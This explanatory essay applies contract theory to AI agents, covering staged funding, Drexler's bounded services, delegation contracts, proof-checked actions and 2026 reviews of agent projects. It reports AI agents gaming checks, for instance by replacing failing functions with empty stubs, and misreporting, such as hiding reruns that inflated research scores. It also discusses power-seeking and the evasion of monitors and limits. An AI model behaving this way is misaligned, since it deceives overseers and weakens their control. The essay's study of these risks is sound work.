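A researcher who has made the breakthrough does not want to hide it, because reporting it gives her a 78% chance of finishing within twelve months, while staying silent would risk random termination.

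Getting honest reports is still expensive for the funder. In this example, it expects to make $1.7 million, compared with $4.7 million if it could do the research itself. About 17% of projects end unfinished, even though all of them were worth continuing.

### Small changes to the reporting rules

Green and Taylor find that the principal gains by making reports slightly burdensome, for instance by requiring paperwork after the soft deadline. The burden is the same for honest and dishonest agents, but it deters lying because an agent planning to lie always has to file the paperwork, while an agent that finishes before the soft deadline never does. If the paperwork becomes too burdensome, the principal loses more by compensating honest agents for it than it gains by deterring lies.

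The principal also does better if the first stage is somewhat harder than the second, since the contract gives the agent more time for the first. The principal should let the agent see its own progress. If neither side knew whether the first breakthrough had happened, random termination would end some nearly finished projects.

The weakest point is the funder's promise to stop at random. In the example, continuing on probation is worth $1.0 million to the funder, so it would rather ignore a draw that ends the project. A researcher who expects that can admit to having made no progress and keep taking the money. Green and Taylor suggest drawing the termination date secretly in advance. Leaving the decision to someone with no stake in the project would also help, just as a company's spending cap holds better when outsiders must approve any increase.

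Setbacks make total spending even harder to control. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues analyse projects in which late setbacks lead the sponsor to choose at random between cancelling and granting an extension. Even under the best contract, a project can run far past its original schedule and still be cancelled. A sponsor that cannot commit to the random choice grants more time. A long overrun followed by cancellation therefore does not prove that anyone managed the contract badly, although a sponsor that wants to cap its spending would want to avoid that outcome.

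The agent sometimes has enough bargaining power to set the reporting terms. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a start-up in this position. If its project is promising, the start-up commits to announcing only the project's completion. It accepts an interim deadline, at which it must admit if it has no prototype, only when investors would otherwise refuse to start. The projects investors want most may therefore have the fewest gates.

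### Findings that the agent would rather hide

In Green and Taylor's model, the agent is tempted to claim progress it has not made, whereas in Li's model the agent is tempted to hide progress. Nobody knows at first whether Li's project is good. Work may produce a success, which everyone can see, or a private finding that proves the project is good and that success is therefore more likely.

If the principal could see findings, it would offer a high bonus for success without a prior finding and a lower bonus for success after one, since an agent who knows the project is good needs less incentive to keep working. If findings are private, an agent with a promising result would hide it under that contract and keep working for the high bonus.

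Li proves that the principal can do no better than announce one series of bonuses in advance and ignore reports. In his main example, each period of work costs the agent 1. A good project has a 50% chance of succeeding in each period of work, and a bad one has a 10% chance.

| Period | Chance the project is good, if no finding yet | Bonus for success | Expected bonus without a finding | Expected bonus with a finding |
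| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 3.57 | 1.43 | – |
| 2 | 60% | 3.61 | 1.23 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 43% | 3.68 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 27% | 2.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

All agents work for the first three periods. From the fourth, an agent without a finding would expect to earn 0.42 from work that costs 1, so it quits. An agent with a finding just breaks even and continues until it succeeds. Because the agents sort themselves, the contract creates a research stage and a development stage without a gate review, where agents could make their progress look better than it is.

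The bonus rises during the research stage because an early finding also gives the agent a chance to earn the generous bonuses still to come. After its own costs, the agent can expect to gain about 1.2 from those later bonuses if it makes a finding in period 1, about 0.8 in period 2, and nothing in period 3. As this expected gain shrinks, the bonus for success has to provide more of the incentive.

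Li points to the US National Institutes of Health, which usually sets each year's grant amount when it makes the award. Its staff read annual progress reports to decide whether to continue funding, but do not adjust the amount based on the findings. As evidence that researchers hold results back, he cites a survey in which 19.8% of life-science faculty said they had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in three years.

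The result depends on the finding being conclusive. If the finding is nearly conclusive, a single series of bonuses is still nearly the best contract, but weaker evidence makes the problem much harder to solve. The principal must also commit to the bonuses in advance. If it could reset the bonus every period, it would cut the bonus as soon as it learned of a finding, and agents would have even more reason to hide their findings.

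The two theories therefore reach different conclusions about whether self-reports are useful, because they make different assumptions about what the agent gains by doing nothing. Green and Taylor's agent profits from every extra month of funding, so the principal can induce honest reports by threatening to stop the project. Li's agent is paid only for success and gains nothing from an idle month. A funder that covers salaries and equipment in advance is closer to Green and Taylor's case, and one that pays only prizes is closer to Li's.

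### An agent that tries too few approaches

An agent may work hard and report honestly but still tackle the problem in the wrong way. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models an agent who can either pursue existing approaches or think of new ones at a private cost. When an approach fails, the agent can't be sure whether the approach is wrong or the problem is hard. The agent does best by alternating between trying new ideas and returning to ones it had set aside.

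When a principal offers a share of the reward, the agent tries too few approaches. Suppose success is worth 100, and a new approach would cost the agent 10 and raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The new approach would add 20 to the expected reward, more than its cost. But an agent with a 40% share would gain only 8, so it keeps working on the old approach. A cap on money or time would not reveal the problem, since the agent is busy throughout and spends no more than it should.

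If both sides know how hard the problem is, the agent's share should start high and fall. Trying a new approach early raises the chance of success in every later period, so the principal gains most by paying for exploration at the start. When difficulty is unknown, repeated failure discourages the agent, and the principal may need to raise the share to keep the agent exploring. Together, these effects can make the best share fall, rise and then fall again.

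Wu's results cover only contracts under which the agent keeps dividing its time between new and old approaches, so they exclude contracts with deadlines. They also contrast with Li's rising bonuses, which is a reason to doubt any general rule about when to pay. A principal has to know what the agent is likely to neglect before choosing a payment schedule.

### What the models assume about the agent

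These contracts work by changing what the agent stands to gain or lose. The table lists the main assumptions behind them and how well each fits an AI agent.

| Assumption | Models that rely on it | Does it fit an AI agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent acts to increase its own pay | All four | Doubtful for the AI system, reasonable for the company that supplies it |
| Work or new ideas cost the agent something | Bonatti and colleagues, Li, Wu | Doubtful, since whoever runs the system pays for the computing |
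| The agent benefits from continued funding, so stopping hurts it | Green and Taylor | Unclear, and it may vary between systems |
| The agent dislikes risk | Bonatti and colleagues | Unclear |
| The agent plans ahead over the whole contract | All four | Depends on whether its memory and goals carry over |
| The principal keeps its promises | Green and Taylor, Li, Wu | Depends on the principal, whoever the agent is |
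| Both sides can recognise final success | All four | Depends on the task |

Theorists already apply such models to AI. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) uses a brand paying an AI marketing agent as one of its standard examples. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defines an AI agent's utility as the user's payment minus the agent's cost of doing the task, and cites growing evidence that AI agents can understand and respond to economic incentives. It also acknowledges that treating AI agents this way partly conflates them with their providers.

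A company that sells an AI service wants revenue, pays for computing and loses income when a customer leaves. It can also secretly lower the quality of the service, for example by running a cheaper model than the customer expects. Contract theory should describe such a company about as well as it describes a builder or a drug company.

An AI system doing the work may change its behaviour when a prompt mentions a bonus, but that does not show that it wants money or would give anything up to get it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, can respond to it, and proposes measuring that response instead of assuming it. It also argues that how much an agent values the future depends on whether its identity continues, including its memory and reputation. A bonus due in month 12 is therefore unlikely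 to motivate a system whose operator clears its memory every night.

Li's contract relies on agents bearing the cost of their work. Agents without a finding leave in period 4 because the work costs them more than they expect to earn. An AI agent that bears no cost would have no reason to leave. It would continue a poor project for as long as somebody supplied the computing, so the principal would need a gate after all.

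In Bonatti and colleagues' model, the loss from hidden effort disappears as the agent becomes indifferent to risk, because the principal can then tie the agent's pay fully to results at no extra cost. An AI agent may well be indifferent to risk, but this solution fails if the agent owns nothing, because it cannot bear the losses, or if it does not care about pay, because it will not work harder for the gains.

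If an AI agent values being kept running, the threat of dismissal can influence it, but the agent also has the same reason as Green and Taylor's researcher to invent progress. If it does not value being kept running, probation will not influence it, though it may still overstate its results for other reasons.

A principal can partly compensate by monitoring more closely. An operator can often record every command an AI agent runs, which few employers could do with a research team, so much of the hidden effort becomes visible. Progress is harder to observe, because the operator may know from the log that the agent ran 400 experiments but not whether any of them brought the solution closer.

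## Two proposals for dividing AI work into bounded tasks

Handing out work in small pieces is one way to make an AI agent's progress easier to judge. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, would divide large projects among many AI systems and let people choose the plan. A group at Google DeepMind would keep splitting a task until somebody can check each part.

### People choose the plan

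Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that developers can build advanced AI as a growing collection of *services* rather than a single powerful agent with its own goals. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A machine translation system, for example, may draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world, but its job ends with the translated text. Drexler expects services to cover nearly everything people do, including the development of new services.

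In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler restates how such services would handle a large project. Several AI systems draft competing plans, and others criticise them. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems on problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems, each with defined authority and a budget, carry out the parts. People revise the plan when monitoring reveals problems. Drexler compares this to how institutions sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding everything.

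The choice of plan is a gate, and the specialised systems work only within the stages that choice authorises. Unlike at most gates in company product development, the planner does not also do the work, so it has one less reason to exaggerate.

A planning system could still learn to exaggerate if its developers rewarded it for the results it brings about. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if people adopt it, and the chance that they do is 50% if the system describes it honestly and 90% if it plays down the risks. The system's expected reward is then 5 for honesty and 9 for playing down the risks. Drexler would instead reward it for how well a plan would work if people adopted it, which is 10 either way, so playing down the risks gains nothing. He warns that commercial competition could bring the problem back, since companies that sell AI advice profit when customers like the advice.

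### What an AI system could gain from power

Drexler's proposal is partly a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that for a wide range of goals, an AI system would do better if it survived, kept its goal intact and acquired more resources. On this argument, it might seek power and resist correction. Even a goal with a narrow subject can put no limit on the resources used to pursue it. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

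Drexler accepts this argument for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but not for bounded tasks. A system that must finish by Friday on a fixed budget gains nothing from resources that would only be useful next year. Looking for them would waste time and money, so developers who want fast, economical systems would select against that behavior. This holds however capable the system is because, as Bostrom also argued, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

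Drexler makes a similar argument about correction in an essay on what he calls open agencies. He contrasts an agent that may defend its goals with a planning model that treats each new goal as another prompt. If the plan already allows for revision, changing course does not threaten anything the system is trying to protect.

Shah notes, however, that a service could have a reason to pursue such subgoals if they help before the task ends. Suppose an agent could spend two hours getting into a server it has no permission to use, and then work twice as fast. If it had three hours of work left, it would take 3.5 hours instead. If it had 40 hours left, it would finish in 22. The break-even point is four hours, so a deadline limits the incentive to take resources but doesn't remove it.

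An agent judged only on whether it finishes would also lose out if its operator stopped it halfway, even if the task was due that evening. The principal therefore has to limit the permitted effects separately and treat stopping when told to as an acceptable result. Drexler's definition of a task includes its purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. His conclusion is sound for tasks bounded in all these ways, but much weaker for tasks with only a budget and a deadline.

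### Can AI services compete with a single agent?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo's main objection, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He doubts that many complex tasks divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

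Shah has a related objection. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems assembled from separate parts. He therefore expected services to come first and more integrated systems to replace them once developers had enough data and computing power.

Drexler replied to Shah by email that the apparent advantage of a unified agent comes from hiding its complexity. Designing a bridge, for example, still requires someone or something to establish what the client wants, propose designs, test them and compare the results. Drexler thinks keeping these steps separate makes them easier to inspect, and that human guidance is part of what makes the product valuable.

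His open-agency essay also addresses part of Ngo's dilemma. The same very capable model could fill any or all of the roles, so Ngo's essay could be one task for one strong model. But because the model's ability would no longer limit what it can do in each role, the limits must come from the information, permissions and budget that the role receives.

Using one model everywhere also weakens the safeguard of having several critics. Drexler argues that many AI systems with different histories and opposing jobs would find it hard to collude, because a single critic could expose a deceptive plan. Suppose each critic misses a flawed plan 20% of the time. Five critics whose mistakes are independent would all miss it about 0.03% of the time, but five copies of one model with the same blind spot might all miss it 20% of the time. A principal who wants the benefit of several critics therefore has to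 find ones with different blind spots.

### A dangerous plan from a harmless planner

Ngo was more worried about the service that coordinates the others. It would need broad knowledge and might have to run for a very long time to carry out complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this service into bounded ones too, which again raises the question of whether a divided system can compete.

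In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai raised a problem that remains even if the planner's task is short. Someone could ask it for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan might involve deceiving people who would try to stop it, or even human extinction. Such a plan would involve seeking power even though the planner has no goals beyond delivering it. Shah agreed that the danger had moved "one level up", but thought this made it easier to deal with because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out. Dai worried that someone in a hurry would remove that review and connect the planner directly to systems that act on its plans.

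Drexler would divide "cure cancer" into separate tasks, such as developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems and allocating money. People would oversee the sensitive parts, especially experiments on living subjects and clinical use, as law and institutional rules often already require. This is a sensible way to run a research programme, but it relies on the people in charge wanting to keep the tasks separate. Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments on this point were not strong enough to convince everyone.

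### Can bounded tasks serve an open-ended aim?

Ngo expected efficiency to push people out of the process. If a chief executive cannot improve on one AI system's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. The remaining system might then receive a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

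A series of properly bounded tasks can still serve an open-ended goal. Suppose a company gives an AI system €1 million and three months to earn as much as it can. The system returns €1.2 million, and a scheduling program issues the same task again with the larger sum. If every quarter brings the same 20% return, the budget for the twentieth quarter is about €32 million. Each task ends on time and within its budget, and none has a goal beyond its quarter, but the overall aim is open-ended because the scheduling rule keeps issuing the next task.

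Drexler accepts that a whole system can drift in this way. He expects AI services collectively to acquire resources, improve their technology and preserve themselves, much as companies in an economy do. He calls these tendencies *tropisms*, after the way plants grow towards light, and argues that they do not amount to a single will. A system with no overall planner is less likely to devise a secret strategy against the people supervising it, but it could still accumulate resources or cause damage.

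The main protection is therefore the person who decides whether to issue another task. Drexler thinks senior people will keep that role, because AI systems that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and because human choice need not be slow. People can authorise quick responses in advance as part of a long-term strategy, and a decision maker under pressure could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice".

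That addresses the concern about speed better than the concern about control. Companies' experience suggests that senior managers often have the authority to stop projects but don't use it. Someone who picks quickly from five plans, all written by AI systems, is unlikely to notice that they all expand the systems' budget. In the example, a €2 million limit on the money the system controls would stop the growth in the fifth quarter, when the budget would otherwise reach about €2.07 million. The limit, like a company's cap on total spending, would work best if the people who profit from the next quarter could not raise it.

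### Splitting a task until someone can check it

Drexler leaves open how small a task should be. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Nenad Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest a rule. They propose a design, which they have not tested, for markets in which AI agents and people hire one another, often through long chains of subcontractors.

Under *contract-first decomposition*, a principal delegates a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the result would be too subjective, expensive or complicated to check, the principal splits the task and keeps splitting until available methods, such as automated software tests or formal proofs, can check each part.

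The rule works well for much software. A request for "a better online shop" is too vague to verify, but the principal can split off a function that calculates sales tax and check it against 200 orders for which the correct tax is known. The rule is harder to apply to research, where staged funding is most useful.

Suppose a Spanish maker of electric cargo bikes asks an AI agent whether to start selling in Poland. Nobody can verify a yes-or-no answer when the agent delivers it, so the company splits the question into parts.

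| Part of the study | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices of named rivals | Compare them with saved copies of the sellers' web pages | Very little |
| A complete list of rivals | See whether it includes ten rivals the company knows about but did not mention | Rivals the company doesn't know |
| Interviews with 400 delivery firms | Call 40 of them back | Whether firms that express interest will buy |
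| Sales forecast | Repeat the calculation | Whether the assumptions are right |
| Recommendation | None before the launch | Nearly everything |

The rule requires the company to split the forecast again. If Poland has 20,000 suitable delivery firms and 6% of them buy two bikes at €5,000 each, sales would be €12 million. The number of firms and the price are easy to check, but the 6% is not.

So the company divides the 6% into two parts. In the interviews, 30% of firms said they would buy, and the forecast assumes that one in five of these will. The company can check the 30%. The one in five comes from earlier electric van launches. If the agent had used electric scooter launches instead, it might have found one in 15, which would cut the forecast to €4 million. If the company needs €8 million to break even, its decision depends on which products are a fair comparison. The company could split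 the question further by listing the ways cargo bikes resemble vans and scooters, but someone would still have to judge which similarities matter.

The splitting stalls at this point because each round produces more checkable facts but leaves a smaller, equally uncertain judgement. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that some work is like this, and write that open-ended research requires either an agent the principal has strong reason to trust or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. For subjective tasks, they expect people to specify what they value through repeated feedback.

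The company could also pay for better evidence by offering 50 bikes for sale in Warsaw for three months. Sales are easy to verify, and the company could rely on them instead of the argument about vans and scooters. The trial would cost more than a desk study, and the company would still have to judge how well Warsaw represents the rest of the country. But the trial is a bounded stage, and its results would be worth considering at a gate.

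Checking the parts can also miss a fault in the whole. Every section of the study could pass even if none mentioned that Poland was about to restrict cargo bikes on pavements. Tomašev and colleagues describe a malicious version of this problem, in which someone splits a harmful project into tasks that look innocent. The agents given the tasks may be unable to recognise the purpose, because it becomes visible only when someone combines the results.

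A market that used this rule would also favour work that is easy to check. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of Drexler's report relays a similar worry, that AI services will naturally be better at hitting measurable targets, such as clicks and profits, than at providing real value. The bike company, for example, might get a flawless table of prices that does very little to help it decide.

### Escrow, progress reports and cancellation

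Once a task is small enough to verify, Tomašev and colleagues would have the parties write a *smart contract* for it, a program that carries out the agreed terms automatically. The program holds the principal's payment in *escrow*, where neither side can reach it, until someone approves the work. The agent also deposits a stake, which it can lose.

If the principal does nothing during an agreed dispute period, the contract treats the task as successful and pays the agent. To challenge the work, the principal must deposit a matching sum. If an automatic procedure cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. This protects an agent from a principal who refuses to pay for good work. But, like a company's project gate that defaults to "go", it can also let bad work through when the principal is too busy to check it.

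Suppose the company pays €2,000 for the market study, the agent's provider stakes €500, and inventing the interviews would save the provider €600. If the company finds out in time, the provider loses both the payment and the stake, €2,500 in total. The provider would gain by cheating only if the chance of being caught was below 24%. Calling back 40 firms would almost certainly expose an entirely invented survey. The same stake does little to encourage a good forecast, because the company learns the actual sales long after the dispute period ends. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, the only penalty left by then is a lower reputation score for the agent.

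The parties also agree in advance how often the agent will report progress and whether the principal can inspect the work itself. For long or critical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring intermediate steps as well as the final result. A contract can name a backup agent that takes over automatically if the first one misses a checkpoint. When something goes wrong, the system may reassign the task if the damage is reversible, but it must stop or call a person if the task is critical and its effects are irreversible.

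Contracts must include compensation for cancellation, so the principal has to pay to use its option to abandon. If finishing the study would cost another €1,000 and cancelling costs €200, the company should continue whenever the remaining work is worth more than €800. It will therefore sometimes pay for work that is worth less than it costs. A low fee keeps that loss small and still gives the agent's provider some protection if the company cancels after the provider has reserved computing time.

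### Who is liable when agents hire agents?

Suppose the company hires agent B, B hires C to run the interviews, C hires D to make the calls, and D invents the answers. The company has no contract with D and may not know that D exists. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts, so the company claims from B, B from C, and C from D. Each agent must verify the work of the one it hired and pass on a signed record of the check.

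This spares the company from auditing everyone in the chain, but it depends on how well B can check C and C can check D. If each check catches 80% of invented interviews, C and B together would miss 4% when B looks at the original recordings. If B merely confirms that C signed the record, they would miss 20%, and more signatures would not reduce that figure.

For long chains, the proposal adds *liability firebreaks*, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The first option is effectively insurance, so its value is limited by what the provider can pay. The second is a gate that applies when responsibility would otherwise become too spread out.

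Agents further down the chain should also have less authority. Agent B might have access to the company's customer list and its budget, but D needs only a set of phone numbers and permission to call them. If an outsider takes control of D, they could get those numbers but not the company's money.

### Overhead, tired reviewers and surprises

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that negotiating, writing contracts and verifying results can cost more than a small task is worth. They therefore set a minimum complexity so that short, predictable and unimportant tasks should skip the procedure. Contract-first decomposition increases the overhead because it turns one task into many. If the overhead is €10 per contract, splitting the €2,000 study into 40 parts adds €400, or 20%.

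Checks also take up people's attention. If each of the 40 parts produced three requests for approval, and each took five minutes to read properly, the company would need ten hours of a manager's time. A manager with one hour would have 30 seconds for each. Tomašev and colleagues expect people in this position to approve requests without much thought. They recommend letting routine work proceed and requiring a written justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They also warn against keeping a person in the process merely to take the blame.

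They go further for very uncertain work, where they think people should step in through "ad-hoc escalation rather than pre-defined checkpoints". Preset checks can work well when conditions are stable, but an agent that discovers Poland's new restrictions on its second day should report them at once, because a review at the end of the month would come after several weeks of wasted work.

This is a serious criticism of gates on a fixed timetable, but not of limits on what an agent may do between gates. Escalation works only if the agent or a monitor recognises that something important has happened and tells a person. An agent that has misunderstood its task may see nothing to report, and the theory of hidden progress gives reasons why an agent might stay silent. A principal can ask for immediate reports of surprises and also set a spending limit that stops the work if no report arrives. Cooper's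 red flags serve a similar purpose between gates in company projects.

### A proof before every action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an AI agent must prove that an action respects the contract before the action can take place. The aim is to prevent breaches rather than deal with them afterwards, as escrow and liability do, because compensation cannot undo every harm and the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person who must answer for harm.

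The parties write their conditions in a formal language that a computer can check. The agent then works inside a controlled environment called the *Airlock* and can affect the outside world only through approved tools. It must submit a proof with each request to use a tool, and a small program checks that proof. If the proof fails, the tool does not run and the agent receives an error message. The agent has to find the proof, which may be difficult, but checking it is much easier.

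The central condition is

for every s′ allowed by D(i, s), C(s′) is true.

Here s is the situation before the action, and i is what the agent asks the tool to do. D is a model of the tool, which lists every situation s′ that could arise during the action, and C is the set of conditions in the contract. Some facts may be hidden from the agent, so the proof must hold for every situation consistent with what the agent can see.

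In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a visa and three nights in hotels. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds €300 for the agency.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof that the booking satisfies the contract. The agent requests a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for €900. Later, a fraudulent email tells it to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks the request. The Airlock does not need to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud, because neither action satisfies the contract.

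The budget works without a separate limit on each payment. If the agent spends another €700 on the second night, it can still prove that a third booking of up to €400 is allowed, but not one of €450, whatever reason it gives.

Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the conditions hold throughout the work for every possible agent, including a malicious one, and checked their proofs by computer. The guarantee assumes that the models of the tools are accurate and that the agent cannot get around the Airlock. It does not depend on the agent's goals, which is a major advantage over contracts that rely on pay or penalties.

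The system also protects the agency, because the Airlock releases the €300 without asking the family once the agent proves that the family has its three bookings and the visa. Nöldeke and Schmidt's option contract needed a court that could verify delivery, whereas here a program verifies it.

### What a proof cannot cover

The contract limits the family's loss but does not guarantee a trip. If every acceptable hotel on the third night costs €450, the agent cannot finish. After 30 days the family gets the €300 back, which does not cover the €1,600 it has committed for the first two nights. A refused visa would leave the family in a similar position unless the hotels allowed it to cancel.

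A contract may also fail to express what the parties meant. Ciliberto and colleagues describe one that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. Every action could satisfy the contract, yet the trip would be useless. They suggest using other AI systems to search for such absurd but permitted outcomes before anyone signs. That should catch some omissions, though it cannot show that nothing is missing.

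Some conditions, such as whether a hotel suits a family, have no formula. The parties instead appoint an *expert*, which may be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The proof then shows only that the expert gave the hotel a score of at least 7. A hotel could write its description to get a higher score (window dressing). Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing experts on difficult cases and limiting repeated requests for a better verdict.

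The bike company's market study shows how far the method could go.

| Requirement | Could the agent prove it? |
| --- | --- |
| The study costs no more than €2,000 | Yes, if the payment tools work as described |
| Customer data goes only to named recipients | Yes, if the agent has no other way to send it |
| The file contains 400 completed interviews | Yes, but the survey service must vouch that real firms answered |
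| The forecast uses a fair comparison | Only that an appointed expert approved it |
| The study leaves out nothing important | No, because nobody can list everything in advance |
| The company should enter Poland | No |

The first two rows limit spending and some effects on the world, which are the limits a principal most needs when it cannot trust the agent. These limits would hold even if the study proved worthless. The later rows still need the same human judgement.

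Even a harmless and useful action can fail if the agent does not find a proof in time. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often this happens in practice, or whether the work an agent completes is worth the effort of writing the contract and finding the proofs. They say that such tests must count completed work as well as violations, since a system that rejected every request would commit no violations. Two parties who have agreed to harm a third can also follow such a contract perfectly, so they suggest requiring outside approval or disclosure for some kinds of agreement.

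## What reviews of AI agents' work found in 2026

Contract-first decomposition depends on parts that somebody can check. During 2026, companies and researchers gave AI agents projects that would once have taken people months, and described how they checked the results. The agents did well where automatic tests could show whether the work was finished. They did much worse at open-ended research, where only an expert could judge the result, and some overstated what they had achieved.

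### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and he was tired of fixing crashes caused by memory mistakes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May. The AI usage cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

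The project had several gates.

| Gate | What came before it |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the full translation | Agents translated 3 of the 1,448 files, and other agents reviewed them |
| Start of testing | Agents fixed about 16,000 errors that stopped the program from compiling |
| Merge into Bun's main code | Every test passed on all six supported platforms |
| Public release | Users tried preview versions |

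The test suite was the most important check. Sumner's team had written it in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the old program and the new one. It made about 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23.

Before the merge, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and that the agents had not skipped any. He had reason to check, because when he had earlier asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, they hid errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty stand-ins. He then changed the instructions for the reviewing agents, separate copies of Claude whose only job was to find faults, and the stand-ins stopped within hours.

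Sumner also kept the option of abandoning the rewrite. Early in the project he wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", in a comment that the Hacker News user legerdemain later quoted. Users still had the old version until the merge, so if he had abandoned the rewrite before then, he would have lost only some money and a few days of work.

After the merge, Sumner was still not ready to release the new version of Bun. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, began using it on 17 June, and the programmer Simon Willison found the unreleased version's number in his own copy of the tool (Willison, 2026). By July, Sumner knew of 19 things the rewrite had broken, and his team had fixed them all. One fault had cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test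 had. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

### GitHub's rewrite in 128 pieces

GitHub also rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in Rust. Stephen Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. His teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Agents wrote most of the 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000, according to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026).

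Sumner had replaced everything at once because he expected temporary code linking the old and new versions to cause trouble. GitHub replaced its program gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team used 128 *pull requests*, proposed code changes that others can review before accepting them. GitHub combined automated tests with human review while it kept releasing new versions. Each piece had its own gate, and users could reveal a fault before much other code depended on it. As of October, the fastest way of running the new software was still optional.

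Jovanović points out that nobody read all 800,000 lines of code. If they all went through the 128 pull requests, each request contained more than 6,000 lines on average. At an illustrative 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 67 working weeks to read them. The reviewers must have relied on automated tests for much of the code they didn't read.

In both rewrites, success meant that the new program did whatever the old one did, and the agents could test that thousands of times a day. This is an unusual advantage, because a team building something new has no existing program to compare against.

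These projects are also a favourable sample. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists other recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, but companies have less reason to publicise a rewrite they discarded. GitHub sells coding agents, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Their accounts show what agents can do with strong tests, but not how often such projects succeed.

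### Research with a score to beat

Some research also has strong checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods to reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measured each fault. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark whose scores they had not been trying to improve, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to raise scores.

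But a score can also encourage manipulation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

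On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch adjusted for this and counted only legitimate improvements. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns at all.

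Reporting only the best of several runs can make a gate much easier to pass. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs due to luck, and the principal continues if the score is at least 52. A single run passes 16% of the time. If the agent runs the method ten times and reports the best score, it passes 82% of the time. If the principal instead reruns the finished method four times and requires an average of at least 52, the useless method passes only about 2% of the time.

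Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of that method without saying so. Rerunning the experiment would confirm only the score, so the principal needs a reviewer who knows the field to identify where the idea came from.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied work that had no score. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data that doesn't fit its assumptions. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and extra computing to produce a paper. The original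 authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

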